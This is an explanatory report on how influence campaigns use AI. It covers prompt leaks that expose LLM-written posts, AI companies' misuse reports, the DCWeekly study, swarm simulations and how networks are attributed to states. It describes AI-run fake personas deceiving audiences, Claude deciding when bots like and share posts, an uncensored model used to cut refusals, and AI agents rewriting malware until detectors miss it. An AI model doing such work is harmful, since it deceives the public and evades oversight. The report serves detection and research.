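Alethea investigates online influence campaigns for paying clients. Its *PromptPasta* (2025) describes a network of at least 400 accounts on X that mostly praised members of the second Trump administration. The accounts posted only replies, usually 5 to 15 minutes after the original post and sometimes within a minute. They worked mainly on weekdays, between about 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Eastern time. The timing suggests an organised effort, but it doesn't show that AI wrote the replies, because paid staff could have kept the same hours and pace.

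A later study found stronger evidence of automation. The Insider's *Researchers uncover an American botnet supporting the Trump administration* reports on work by Bot Blocker, a project that tracks bot networks. Bot Blocker had found more than 1,360 accounts in the network, which Clemson University and Alethea detected first, according to the article. A quarter of the posts appeared at a rate of more than 200 words a minute, and the accounts always left at least 10 seconds between posts.

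A 40-word reply posted 12 seconds after the previous one works out at 200 words a minute. Hardly anyone types that fast, but a person could paste from a file of prepared replies. Speed is much better evidence of an LLM if each reply also answers the details of a post that appeared a minute earlier, because nobody could have prepared it. Slow posting is little evidence against an LLM, because an operator can program the software to wait.

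Accounts in the network also contradicted one another. About 140 of them had been calling for the release of government files on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender. On 7 July 2025 the Justice Department said it would not release a "client list". Some of the accounts then defended the decision, while others attacked Attorney General Pam Bondi and President Trump. Alethea attributes the split to automated software that took material from different partisan sources.

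This explanation is plausible, but the split is weak evidence of AI. Shawn Eib, Alethea's head of investigations, told NBC that the split mimicked the reaction of Trump's real supporters, according to Futurism. Human operators could also have deliberately put personas on both sides, as the Internet Research Agency did. The profiles were better evidence that the accounts were fake. Most had been set up in batches on the same dates, and many used stolen pictures.

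### Prompt leaks

A prompt leak is a post that accidentally contains the model's instructions, refusal or self-description. It happens when software posts the model's output without anyone reading it first.

The fox8 case began when Yang and Menczer, using an idea from two Twitter users, searched for tweets containing "as an ai language model", a phrase that can reveal AI-written text posted by mistake. They found it in 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts, posted between October 2022 and April 2023. They checked 100 of the accounts by hand and found that 76 probably belonged to people sharing or reposting something ChatGPT had written, so treating the phrase as proof of a bot would have been wrong about three times in four.

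Yang and Menczer then noticed that some of the remaining accounts kept linking to the same three websites, which posed as news outlets and tried to get visitors to install suspicious software. One was fox8.news. They searched for links to these sites and found the botnet's 1,140 accounts.

Of the leaked messages, 81 percent were refusals to write something harmful. Harmless requests rarely produce refusals, so this figure doesn't show that most of the bots' posts were harmful. The accounts mainly promoted cryptocurrency, so the first well-documented botnet to use ChatGPT was apparently a commercial scheme. Nothing in the study connects it to a government.

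*Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) described a political network of 686 accounts on X that had made more than 130,000 posts since January of that year. The accounts posed as American conservatives and only replied to other people's posts, which got them a few dozen views at a time without any real followers. By mid-September the network had received 2,453 reposts and 3,131 likes, about one like for every 40 posts. Many of its replies were harmless remarks about sport, probably as camouflage.

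Leaked text in the posts revealed two models used in succession and some of the operator's instructions, none of which style or speed could have shown. On 7 May 2024 one account replied to Senator Sherrod Brown by introducing itself as an AI language model trained by OpenAI. In June the network switched to Dolphin, an open model whose developer had modified it to refuse fewer requests. Linvill and Warren identified Dolphin because its name kept appearing in the posts. One reply about immigration ended with a note that it avoided mentioning Israel, as instructed, and a baseball post included a statement that it left out gambling.

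The leaks didn't reveal who ran the network. Linvill and Warren thought it was highly unlikely to be the work of a lone enthusiast, given the number of accounts and the technical skill involved. They also thought its targets didn't suggest a foreign state. The network had supported Frank LaRose in Ohio's Republican Senate primary, taken sides in a Republican House primary in Arizona, and defended North Carolina's voter identification law. They concluded that a domestic campaign was "possible, if not likely".

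The finding that the network was probably not foreign should be as well known as the number of accounts. The network used an LLM and hundreds of coordinated profiles of fake Americans during a presidential election. Anyone who took proof of AI as proof of foreign involvement would have blamed Russia or China for what was more likely the work of other Americans.

The evidence about the 2025 network is similar, but there is less of it. Alethea found one apparent leak, an error message, and tried to reproduce it with several companies' models. Google's Gemini produced exactly the same words, though not every time. This test is useful but, as Alethea acknowledges, not conclusive. Alethea also asked Gemini where the message came from, and Gemini attributed it to a Google model. That answer is worth very little, because a chatbot can confidently name the source of a text without having any record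 of it.

Alethea didn't link the network to any particular operator or foreign country. The Insider calls it American, and the evidence in its article is mainly the causes the accounts promoted, including Ohio politics and, once again, Frank LaRose. Foreign governments rarely care about such causes, but the choice of causes is much weaker evidence of who ran the network than a record of a payment or an order would be.

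Leaks can also hint at an operator's location. In another article, The Insider reports that Bot Blocker found pro-Trump accounts whose AI-written posts sometimes slipped from English into Vietnamese or Burmese. One account that X linked only to the United States posted in Chinese. Such slips suggest the operator's working language but don't indicate who pays them.

### Matches in a company's records

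An AI company can compare what its model generated with what appeared online. In February 2026 OpenAI described a user linked to Rybar, a Russian network with a large following on Telegram. The user asked ChatGPT for a batch of short comments in a single prompt, and it wrote seven tweets. OpenAI found six of them, word for word, on six different X accounts, none of which declared a connection to Rybar.

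The best available proof that AI wrote a post is finding the same long sentences in text that a model generated before anyone posted them. Two people might both write "so true", but they won't independently write the same long sentence. The order matters because people also paste existing posts into chatbots to translate or discuss them.

Even so, OpenAI could not confirm how the tweets got from ChatGPT to the six accounts. One person might have run all six, or someone might have paid their owners or sent them the text. The accounts also appear to have posted material that OpenAI's models didn't write. The match therefore proves where six tweets came from, but not that the accounts were bots or that AI wrote everything they posted.

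Outsiders can't check the comparison, because only the company has the records. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026), for example, shows screenshots of posts on X that OpenAI attributes to ChatGPT, but not the records behind them. OpenAI has little obvious reason to invent misuse of its own product, but it chooses which cases to publish, and readers have to take its word for the most important step, linking the posts to ChatGPT.

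### Who doesn't get caught

Axios' *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024) reports that researchers mostly find these networks by chance or through tips, so the known cases are a poor sample of all the networks that use AI. Posts that leak phrases such as "AI language model" reveal careless operators, because a simple filter would remove many of these posts. For this reason, Yang and Menczer said fox8 was probably "the tip of the iceberg." They may be right, but nobody can estimate how many other networks exist from the ones that leaked.

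Even in a carelessly run network, leaks are too rare to be a reliable test of whether one account uses AI. Yang and Menczer found 1,205 leaks in the recent tweets they collected from fox8, or about one in every 140 tweets. If every tweet were equally likely to contain a leak, an account with 20 tweets would have an 87 percent chance of showing none.

Company records are incomplete in a different way, because each company sees only its own customers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that operators increasingly appeared to use several companies' models. If OpenAI publishes more cases than its competitors, the reason could be that more operators use ChatGPT, or just that OpenAI looks harder and publishes more of what it finds.

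Some operators leave no records with an AI company. When someone uses ChatGPT, each request goes to OpenAI's servers, where the company can keep a copy. But anyone can download an open model, such as Meta's Llama, and run it on a computer they control. The prompts and replies then stay on that computer, so Meta can't match the text to a post or ban the user, and it may never learn that the operation exists.

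In one such case, OpenAI learned of an operation only because the user returned to ChatGPT. A person linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and it refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The user's other reports mentioned locally run Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen. If the user had also written the reports with one of those models, OpenAI would have seen only the refused request.

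Investigators who can't get a company's records have to combine evidence from other sources. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) does this for a Russian network of fake news sites, which it treats as the same operation as Storm-1516. The sites had published stray model output that included a knowledge cutoff of January 2023. John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow whom Recorded Future identifies as the sites' probable operator, had spoken publicly about using an "uncensored" version of Llama. Code for running models locally was also visible on screen during a television interview he gave.

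Together, these findings make a good case that the network ran its own model, but a weaker case for which one. Recorded Future suggests two candidates, partly because they were the most popular uncensored versions of Llama. One is from the Dolphin family, which the probably American network of 2024 also used.

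## What AI changed in scale, cost and quality

Proof that a network used AI does not show what its operators gained from it. They might have used a chatbot to write ten times as many posts, to write the same number with fewer people, or only to correct their English.

AI companies' reports are the main source on this because they describe what operators asked the models to do. OpenAI began publishing reports on misuse in February 2024. By October 2025 it had described more than 40 networks, some run by scammers and hackers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published reports in March, August and November 2025. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine influence operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

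Both series are useful for showing which jobs operators give to AI, but neither can show how common any practice is. Anthropic picks the most notable and novel cases, so an operator who used AI only for translation might never appear.

### The jobs operators give to AI

Influence networks use AI to write comments in bulk. In June 2025 OpenAI described a network, probably Chinese, that used a TikTok video to smear Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist who has criticised Chinese investment. The network used ChatGPT to write 220 comments about the video. TikTok displayed 199 comments under it, so most of the apparent public reaction probably came from the network.

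Another operation in that report, probably Iranian, relied on translation. Its operators wrote prompts in Persian and got back about a dozen tweets at a time in English or Spanish. Accounts posing as residents of the United States, Britain, Ireland and Venezuela then posted them. A typical tweet got 150 to 350 views and no likes. One account that usually wrote in English about Scotland posted in Spanish about Gaza, possibly because an operator mixed up the accounts.

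A chatbot also makes it easy to argue both sides. A Chinese operation that OpenAI called "Uncle Spam" used ChatGPT to write posts for and against American tariffs, often in the same session. The Internet Research Agency seems to have moved staff between its left-wing and right-wing accounts from hour to hour. One person with a chatbot can now write for both sides at once. Most of Uncle Spam's posts on X, however, got few or no likes.

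Making video takes more steps. In October 2025 OpenAI described a Russian operation, "Stop News", whose operators gave ChatGPT a long Russian text and asked for a script. They split the script into two-sentence pieces and had ChatGPT write a video prompt for each, apparently for use with another company's model. Then they had the script translated into French for African audiences. Other videos showed an AI-generated newsreader praising Russia. The newsreader's TikTok channel posted 56 videos, which got between 87 and 63,300 views each. OpenAI saw no sign that real users or news outlets had spread them further.

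The pro-Russian network Matryoshka, also called Operation Overload, uses AI to fake statements by real people. In one video, a lecturer at the University of Montpellier appeared to urge Germans to riot and to vote for the far-right party AfD. The operators had taken footage of her discussing a prize and added an imitation of her voice. Reset Tech and Check First, two organisations that track the network, counted 230 items between July 2023 and June 2024, and 587 between September 2024 and May 2025, most of which involved AI tools. The monthly rate roughly tripled, though some of that rise could be because researchers knew better where to look. Matryoshka also emails its fakes to newsrooms and asks journalists to verify them, which can win press coverage for a video that few people would otherwise have seen.

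AI can also help operators create false identities. Uncle Spam's operators used ChatGPT to make logos for invented groups of American veterans, including one called "Veterans for Justice". In the Iranian operation that OpenAI named "Bogus Bylines" in October 2026, operators posed as seven Western journalists and offered articles to real news outlets. Antoniuk reports that about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under the false names. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), the number grew after the war between the United States and Iran began that year.

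The figure of nearly 100 includes republished articles, so editors accepted fewer separate pieces than that. Seven writers could have produced that many without AI. AI probably mattered more for the quality of the English than for the number of articles. The same operators also used ChatGPT to write large numbers of social media comments, which drew little attention.

A Russian user described in OpenAI's February 2026 report used the same method in Africa to place articles on mainstream news sites under the name "Dr Manuel Godsin". OpenAI found 53 articles with that byline but no trace of his supposed doctorate from the University of Bergen. His photograph also appeared on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. An editor could have discovered the deception by searching the university's library catalogue.

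Operators also ask AI for code. In June 2025 OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese hacking groups who was working on software that would control a fleet of Android phones, swiping and tapping to post and like content. A year later, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reported that the group behind the data-centre posts had asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms.

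Anthropic found a more complete system aimed at Malaysia, which it traced to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul. The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build dashboards for about 1,000 fake accounts on X. A customer could set how many artificial views each target received, and one request was for a million views for the Malaysian prime minister. The dashboards recorded millions of views for one senior official, but Anthropic couldn't check these figures because they came from the seller's own software. Programs of this kind already existed, including Meliorator, which Russian operators used to create and run personas, but a company can now have a model write much of the code.

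Operators also use AI for office work. The network that attacked Baloch used ChatGPT to draft a performance review describing how the network had set up and run the operation. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to write contracts that required a radio station's staff to be loyal to the country's president and to Russia. The operator then had Claude score employees' articles and recommend whom to dismiss.

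### What the "cyber special operations" reports reveal

The most informative office documents came from the user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had reported on the campaign against Sanae Takaichi. That report was one of a regular series on what the documents called "cyber special operations". According to one report, a single province had 300 operators, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The documents listed more than 100 tactics, such as filing false complaints against critics' accounts and impersonating US immigration officials to frighten a dissident.

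Officials may exaggerate in reports to their superiors, so OpenAI looked for outside evidence. One document described spreading a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone for Jie Lijian, a living dissident. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported that hoax in October 2023. OpenAI also found the hashtags the user said the operation had launched against Takaichi, but her attackers' YouTube videos had at most four views. It couldn't confirm many of the other claims, especially those about offline events.

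According to one update, a unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts (under 0.3 percent) had received more than 300 shares or comments. Such a low figure is more credible than a claim of great success would be.

The reports are also good evidence that AI hadn't replaced the troll factory. The teams used AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing, but still employed at least hundreds of people. OpenAI had noticed in October 2025 that operators engaged in different kinds of misuse were adding AI to their existing methods rather than building new operations around it.

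### DCWeekly before and after AI

These cases show what operators did with AI, but not what they would have achieved without it. The best evidence of the difference AI made comes from DCWeekly.org, a Russia-linked site that posed as an American news outlet. The site helped launder more than a dozen invented stories, including the one about Zelensky's yachts, and surrounded them with thousands of ordinary articles, which made it look like a real newspaper.

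Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, could study the site because its operators changed their method abruptly. Until 20 September 2023, the operators copied articles from other outlets almost word for word, and from that date they used an LLM to rewrite them. One article published on the first day included a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

The researchers had downloaded nearly everything on the site before the BBC and Clemson University exposed it in December 2023. They analysed 22,889 articles from April to November of that year.

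| Measure | Before the switch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Main sources | The Gateway Pundit, a pro-Trump site, and RT | Fox News and Russian state media |
| Articles per day, relative to the busier earlier period | 1 | 2.4 |
| Average mix of topics within an article | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Score for mentioning guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Score for mentioning crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Score for US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |
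| Score for international news | 0.70 | 0.83 |

Because output had slumped in the two months before the switch, Wack and colleagues compared the AI period with the busier months before the slump, which makes 2.4 a fairly cautious figure. They also found a statistically significant jump in weekly output at the date of the switch. But they studied only one site and had no similar site that kept its old method for comparison. If the operators also hired staff or got more money that September, the analysis would wrongly attribute the effect of those changes to AI.

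Most of the extra articles were probably rewritten news rather than new fabrications. The study therefore supports the claim that AI more than doubled the rewritten news that the site used as camouflage, but not the claim that it more than doubled the fabrications.

To measure the range of topics, the researchers used a program that sorts words into topics and estimates how much of each article belongs to each one. They used 28 topics and calculated each article's entropy:

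$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{28}p_i\ln p_i$$

Here p<sub>i</sub> is the share of the article on topic i. An article on a single topic scores 0, and one split evenly between two topics scores 0.69. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which Wack and colleagues call "almost twice" as high, although the increase is about 55 percent. In an article with only two topics, a score of 0.29 would mean that the second topic took up about 8 percent of the article, and 0.45 about 16 percent.

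This is an odd way to measure the breadth of a whole site. A newspaper that published 28 articles, each entirely about a different topic, would score 0. The change of sources is more convincing evidence. Before the switch, the operators needed articles that already had the slant they wanted. Afterwards they could take a neutral report, or one in Russian, and have the model add the slant in English. In leaked instructions, they asked it for cynicism about NATO and a favourable view of Republicans. The model also scored articles for importance, which probably helped the operators choose what to publish.

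A separate language model scored articles from June and October 2023 for guns, crime and types of news by estimating how well statements such as "The text mentions guns" fitted them. The October articles also covered the new war between Israel and Hamas, but the scores for guns and crime still rose after the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. The researchers couldn't tell whether the operators wanted more crime stories. The move to Fox News could explain some of the change.

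To test whether the articles became less persuasive as their volume grew, the researchers ran a survey experiment. They randomly chose ten articles about the invasion of Ukraine from each period, showed them to American adults recruited online, and analyzed the responses of 880 participants. After reading, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with the article's main claim and how credible they found the website.

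People who read articles from either period were more likely to agree with the articles' claims than people who hadn't read them. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but chance could explain the difference. Credibility differed by only 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. The older articles were copies of work by human writers at other outlets, so the LLM had roughly matched professional partisan writing, and a search for copied passages wouldn't catch its text.

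The experiment measured how articles affected people who were paid to read them, but few people may have read the originals. The experiment also covered only the war in Ukraine, and with 880 people, it could have missed a small difference.

### Fewer posts from fake accounts on X

Fake accounts on X, by contrast, seem to be posting less. Two Six Technologies found that pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts posted half as much in 2026 as in 2024. Their posts didn't get longer, and there was no major increase in the number of active accounts, which stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country.

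The share of original posts with images more than quadrupled among pro-Russian accounts and doubled among pro-Chinese ones. Pro-Russian accounts also used a median of six languages, up from two. Two Six thinks AI translation explains the increase in languages, but it inferred the use of AI from the pattern and had no records from an AI company. Two Six suggests that operators are trying to avoid X's bot detection and stand out among all the other AI-made material.

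This hasn't worked for most of the accounts. In all three years, the typical account got one like, share or other reaction for every 3 to 50 posts. The exceptions were about 15 pro-Russian accounts a year with tens of thousands of followers, which averaged 17 to 22 reactions per post. In 2026, 72 percent of these accounts' posts were original, compared with 10 percent for the whole group, and the other accounts largely recycled their material.

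Two Six sells services for detecting influence operations, so it has a commercial interest in showing that fake accounts are becoming more sophisticated. Its finding that hardly anyone responds to them is more credible because it helps the business less. A bigger problem is that Two Six left out disposable accounts made to push one story, and accounts that discuss another country's politics without mentioning Russia, China or Ukraine. Operators could be using AI to produce many more of both, and Two Six's figures wouldn't show it.

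The DCWeekly and X results are compatible, because a website looks more like a newspaper if it publishes a lot, while an X account that posts constantly looks like a bot. Operators still mass-produce articles when volume helps them. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Some articles told the same story with opposite slants for different audiences. Anthropic found no evidence that a government was directing the work, and most of the articles it identified drew little visible response.

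How much money AI saves is largely unknown. Wack and colleagues had no information about DCWeekly's costs. A case from Bangladesh suggests that content can be very cheap to produce. One person used a program that requested fake news from Claude in fixed batches, and generated at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories supporting a party that had lost power.

AI doesn't remove the other costs of an influence campaign. The user linked to the Rybar network also had ChatGPT edit or translate plans for campaigns in Africa, the most ambitious of which had a budget of up to $600,000 a year. The plans included local agents and large events, which a chatbot can't provide.

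### Whether finding an audience is still the hard part

Ben Nimmo, the first-named author on OpenAI's June 2025 report, has argued that better tools don't necessarily bring operators better results. The best argument for his view is that influence operations weren't short of content before LLMs. Most tweets from the six networks that Twitter exposed in 2022 got no likes, so writing ten times as many would mostly have added more tweets without likes.

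The six matching tweets from the Rybar user's single prompt come close to a direct test of whether audience or prose quality explains reach. The most viewed tweet got over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed got 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. The sample is small and the tweets' wording differed, but existing audience is a much more plausible explanation for a gap that large than the quality of the prose.

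Other campaigns also seem to have reached the most people through outlets that already had an audience. According to NPR, OpenAI found that the Russian and Iranian campaigns of October 2026 appeared to reach more people by placing stories in established media than by using fake accounts. Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state media distributed the material on radio and television.

This evidence is biased, though. Anthropic sometimes bans operators while they are still building a network, so their low reach may only reflect the early ban. The operators who find an audience may be the ones using models that no company monitors.

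Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues argue the opposing view, that AI will soon be able to build the audience too, in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026. They define a swarm as a group of AI-controlled personas that keep their identities and memories, pursue a common goal, vary what they write and adjust to people's reactions, with little human supervision. A persona that spends a year in a gardening group, remembering details about other members and giving good advice, might earn an audience that a bot pasting slogans under a senator's posts doesn't have. If a hundred such personas later express the same political opinion, the other members may conclude that most people like them hold it.

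Operators already use some of the necessary parts. In a 2025 case, Anthropic found a commercial operation that used Claude to run more than a hundred political bot accounts for paying clients. Claude wrote for the bots and also chose when they would comment on, like or share other people's posts. By 2026, Anthropic was finding operations that kept their instructions in permanent files and reused them across hundreds of sessions, so people producing material for the same campaign didn't need to know one another.

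A group of Russian hackers went further than these influence operations, using AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and to rewrite the malware until they no longer did. An influence operation could in principle use agents in the same way to revise its content in response to audience reactions. But none of the operations described above combined long-lived personas, independent coordination and a real audience that the personas had attracted themselves.

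Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, show that it had at least planned a system for profiling people, creating lifelike personas and adapting messages to their targets. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University described the documents in *The New York Times* in August 2025. The company had collected material on 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and opinion leaders. According to Goldstein and Benson, it had already used its technology in Hong Kong and Taiwan. GoLaxy denied running a bot network or doing psychological profiling.

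Documents like these are good evidence of what a company wanted to build and offered customers, but weaker evidence of what it did, because sales material tends to describe a product as finished. The public evidence doesn't establish how many personas the system ran, how much they did without human help or whether anyone believed them. A profile of a member of Congress doesn't show that the company tried to influence that person or their voters.

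### What the simulations tested

Because nobody has observed a complete swarm, researchers have simulated parts of one. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), Gian Marco Orlando, Luca Luceri and colleagues simulated a social network of LLM agents. In the basic set-up, 10 agents ran an influence campaign and 40 played ordinary users. The researchers gave the campaigners a common goal. In some runs, they also told the campaigners who their teammates were, or let them discuss and vote on a strategy.

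As the campaigners got more structure, they shared one another's posts more, converged on the same messages and spread their hashtag faster. Telling them only who was on their side worked almost as well as letting them plan together. An operator might therefore need to write very few instructions, which supports the claim that swarms could run with little supervision. The experiment didn't test whether the campaigners could change a real person's mind.

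In 2026, Vassar and colleagues described an Australian contest in which bots could influence a fictional election between two candidates, Victor and Marina. Over four weeks, 108 student teams from 18 universities ran bots on a private social network. The bots produced more than 60 percent of the content, over 7 million posts. Simulated citizens then voted, and Victor narrowly won. When the organisers reran the simulation without the students' bots, Marina won, a swing of 1.78 percent.

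That result shows that bots can tip a close election among simulated voters who read a network made up mostly of bots. Real operators rarely get such a large share of the conversation. In a Philippine case OpenAI described in June 2025, a marketing company generated several hundred comments for one Facebook news post. The post received about 23,000 comments, so the company's share was at most a few percent.

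Simulated citizens also don't represent real people well. In the simulated Telegram that Antonakaki and Ioannidis built, the channels were far more alike than real ones and reacted too weakly to the outbreak of a war. Real users can get bored by a post, ask a friend about it or never open the app, and they have beliefs formed long before the campaign began.

Real platforms also remove accounts. The operation against Takaichi reported losing almost 200 in its first few days, a serious problem for any persona that needs a year to earn people's trust. Two Six found that operators on X weren't widely using AI agents to create new accounts, which suggests that they lack the skill or that X's defences stop them. If they lack the skill, better models could supply it quite soon.

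## Tying a network to a state

Attribution is the judgement of who runs a network, and a careful investigator gives it with a stated level of confidence.

Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) sorts the evidence into three categories: technical, behavioural and contextual. Microsoft adapted this scheme from a 2022 framework by James Pamment and Victoria Smith. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) later tested that framework on real cases. The table uses finer categories because different kinds of evidence can mislead in different ways.

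| Evidence | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Several websites on one server | Unrelated customers often use the same hosting company |
| Behavioural | Accounts that keep the same working hours | A time zone covers many countries, and anyone can copy a tactic |
| Linguistic | A phrase translated literally from Russian | Emigrants and speakers of related languages make the same mistakes |
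| Financial | A payment for a web domain | The payer may be acting for an unknown client |
| Documentary | A contract or an internal email | Documents can be forged or boastful |
| Who benefits | Posts that weaken a state's rival | Other governments and sincere users may want the same thing |

Smith and colleagues think financial evidence is often the strongest and also the hardest to get, since it usually takes police powers or a company's private records. Asking who benefits is the weakest method, because some foreign government gains from almost any quarrel.

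The value of a clue depends on what else could have produced it. In terms of odds:

$$\text{odds after the clue}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{P(\text{clue if the state runs the network})}{P(\text{clue if someone else does})}$$

Suppose an account claiming to be Scottish posts a hashtag that begins with a stray Persian letter. An investigator might guess that a network run from Tehran would make such a slip one time in five, and a network of real Scots one time in a thousand. The slip then multiplies the odds of Tehran over real Scots by 200. But Iranian exiles in London might also make it one time in five, in which case it doesn't help distinguish them from Tehran. Investigators can multiply the ratios from several clues only if the clues are independent.

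Microsoft uses three levels of confidence, borrowed from US intelligence agencies. High confidence generally means the information is good enough for a solid judgement, though that judgement could still be wrong. Moderate confidence means the information is credible but too thin or too poorly corroborated for high confidence. Low confidence means the information is questionable or fragmentary.

These definitions describe the quality of the evidence, but people often read them as percentages. Smith and colleagues compare several scales in a table that places Microsoft's "high" at 60 to 79 out of 100, but in a worked example they use "high" for 80 percent or more. Readers who see "high confidence" in a news story therefore need to find out what the investigators meant by it.

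### Four claims about a state

People use "a Russian network" for at least four different claims.

| Claim | What it means | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned with Russia | The posts suit Russian aims | The posts themselves |
| Originates in Russia | The operators work there | Logins, devices and IP addresses |
| Contracted by the Russian state | The state paid someone to do it | Contracts and payments |
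| Directed by the Russian state | Officials chose the aims or gave orders | Instructions, and reports back to officials |

A sincere user can be aligned with Russia without any contact with it. A network can originate in Russia and belong to a private business, or originate in Ghana and be run on orders from Moscow. Smith and colleagues use a scale with ten degrees of state responsibility, which Jason Healey devised for cyberattacks. For example, they call an operation "state-shaped" if outsiders control it with some informal help from officials, and "state-ordered" if the government orders outsiders to carry it out.

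Their worked example shows how easily alignment with a state's messaging can become part of a claim that the state was involved. They examined 86 clusters of posts about Ukrainian corruption from the second half of 2023 and concluded with high confidence that Russia had shaped or coordinated the operation. They had no record of payments, contracts or orders from officials. Part of their case was that the posts matched Russian state messaging, but analysts had classed the clusters as pro-Kremlin partly because of that match. Better evidence was that a group called the Digital Army of Russia had issued instructions for the campaign. Ukraine's Centre for Strategic Communications, which is not a neutral party, supplied much of the data and co-published the study.

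### The accounts that posed as Scots

*What's Hiding Under the Kilt?* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) attributes more than 80 accounts on X to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the force that protects the country's regime. The accounts' operators posed as people in Britain, especially Scotland, and 90 percent of the accounts used female personas. From late 2021 the accounts posted about 250,000 messages, mainly for Scottish independence and against Conservative politicians and Israel. The paper includes the reasoning behind the attribution, so readers can check each step.

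They included an account only if it met all five of these conditions:

1. It posted about Scottish independence.
2. It dated from 2021 or later.
3. Nothing in its profile identified a real person outside the platform.
4. It shared several pictures or other items that the campaign had made and its accounts commonly used.
5. It belonged to a group of at least four accounts whose timing and choice of app were too similar to be plausible as chance.

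The conditions establish which accounts belong together, which is rightly settled before the question of who runs them. None refers to Iran. Many sincere supporters of independence would meet the first three, and one who reposted some of the network's pictures might meet the fourth. The fifth matters most, because real people rarely keep the same hours and habits as three strangers. But Linvill and Warren don't say how similar the accounts had to be, or how many such groups the same search would find among real Scots.

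The evidence pointing to Iran starts with three fake news sites, Nio Thinker, Savannah Time and EvenPolitics, which Microsoft had named as Iranian in August 2024. Linvill and Warren found that all three shared one IP address with several other sites, including notourwar.com. That site ran the same version of WordPress, a popular program for building websites, with the same combination of add-ons.

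Unrelated websites often share an address, because hosting companies commonly put many small customers on one server. Smith and colleagues describe an address that hosted about 1,700 websites. A hosting company could also install the same add-ons on all the sites on a server. When the Institute for Strategic Dialogue traced sites that the Russian broadcaster RT was using to get round an EU ban, it required at least two technical matches, such as an address and a Google Analytics code. Traffic data from two sites with the same code goes to the same account, which is much harder to explain by a shared host. Linvill and Warren had two matches too, but one hosting company could account for both. Their link also depends on Microsoft having been right about the first three sites.

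The next piece of evidence is a story that notourwar.com published on 16 November 2023. It claimed that American personnel at Souda Bay, a naval base in Crete, had exposed US help for Israeli targeting in Gaza. Linvill and Warren judged the story an apparent fabrication and found no earlier version. The accounts posing as Scots began spreading it three days after it was published. At least 35 of them posted about it, at least 238 times in total, with hashtags that nobody outside the network used. The only other accounts that Linvill and Warren found sharing it on X posted links with comments in Persian.

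On 20 November the outlet IUVM Press published the same text word for word. In 2020 the US Justice Department had seized ten domains associated with IUVM, saying they were "used by or on behalf of" the IRGC.

Websites often copy each other, so IUVM could have copied the article simply because somebody there had read it and liked it. The accounts' behaviour is harder to explain. They were promoting the story a day before IUVM published it, so they probably hadn't found it there. If they were ordinary readers of notourwar.com, some other readers should have shared the story too. Linvill and Warren could have missed posts that users had deleted, but they probably didn't miss every post by other readers.

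The last link is the phrase "Olympics with the taste of blood", which accounts across the network used to attack Israeli athletes in late July and early August 2024. The phrase had just appeared on IUVMarchive.org, a site affiliated with IUVM Press. Linvill and Warren found it on no other website and only very rarely on social media. One activist could have copied it, or two people could have translated the same slogan, but it is much less likely that many unconnected Scots all took it from the site that week.

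Linvill and Warren add that the network's opinions suit Iran. This is weak evidence, because many real Scots support both independence and the Palestinians.

The evidence that the network was Iranian is good, but less of it points to the IRGC in particular. The shared server links the network only to sites that Microsoft called Iranian. The story and the phrase both link it to the IRGC through IUVM, so they aren't independent of each other. IUVM's connection to the IRGC rests on what American officials said in 2020. If those officials were wrong, or if other people had since taken over the IUVM name, the network could be Iranian without being the IRGC's. Linvill and Warren judge that it was run "by or on behalf of" the IRGC, which covers contractors as well as staff, and they don't give a level of confidence.

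*From Texas to Tehran* (Murray and Linvill, March 2026) disclosed a network of at least 62 accounts on X, Instagram and Bluesky, which it also attributes to the IRGC. One group wrote in Spanish and claimed to live in places such as Texas, California and Venezuela, while the other wrote in English and claimed to live in Scotland, England and Ireland. The Jerusalem Post reports that the study linked the accounts to the earlier Scottish campaign.

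Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien describe two of the clues linking the accounts to Iran in *How Iran-linked social media accounts faked Irish and Scottish profiles*. An account posing as a Briton copied another account's post and accidentally typed a Persian character at the start of a hashtag. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in late February, the accounts dropped local politics and began posting footage of Iranian strikes. An exile with a Persian keyboard could have made the typo, but would be much less likely to glorify Ayatollah Khamenei, as these accounts did. A sincere supporter of Iran might glorify him, but the accounts also posted the same footage and hashtags as one another, which suggests coordination.

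Linvill told PolitiFact that the operators create such accounts by hand and work their way into particular communities, so most of the accounts are sockpuppets rather than bots.

### When Iran went offline

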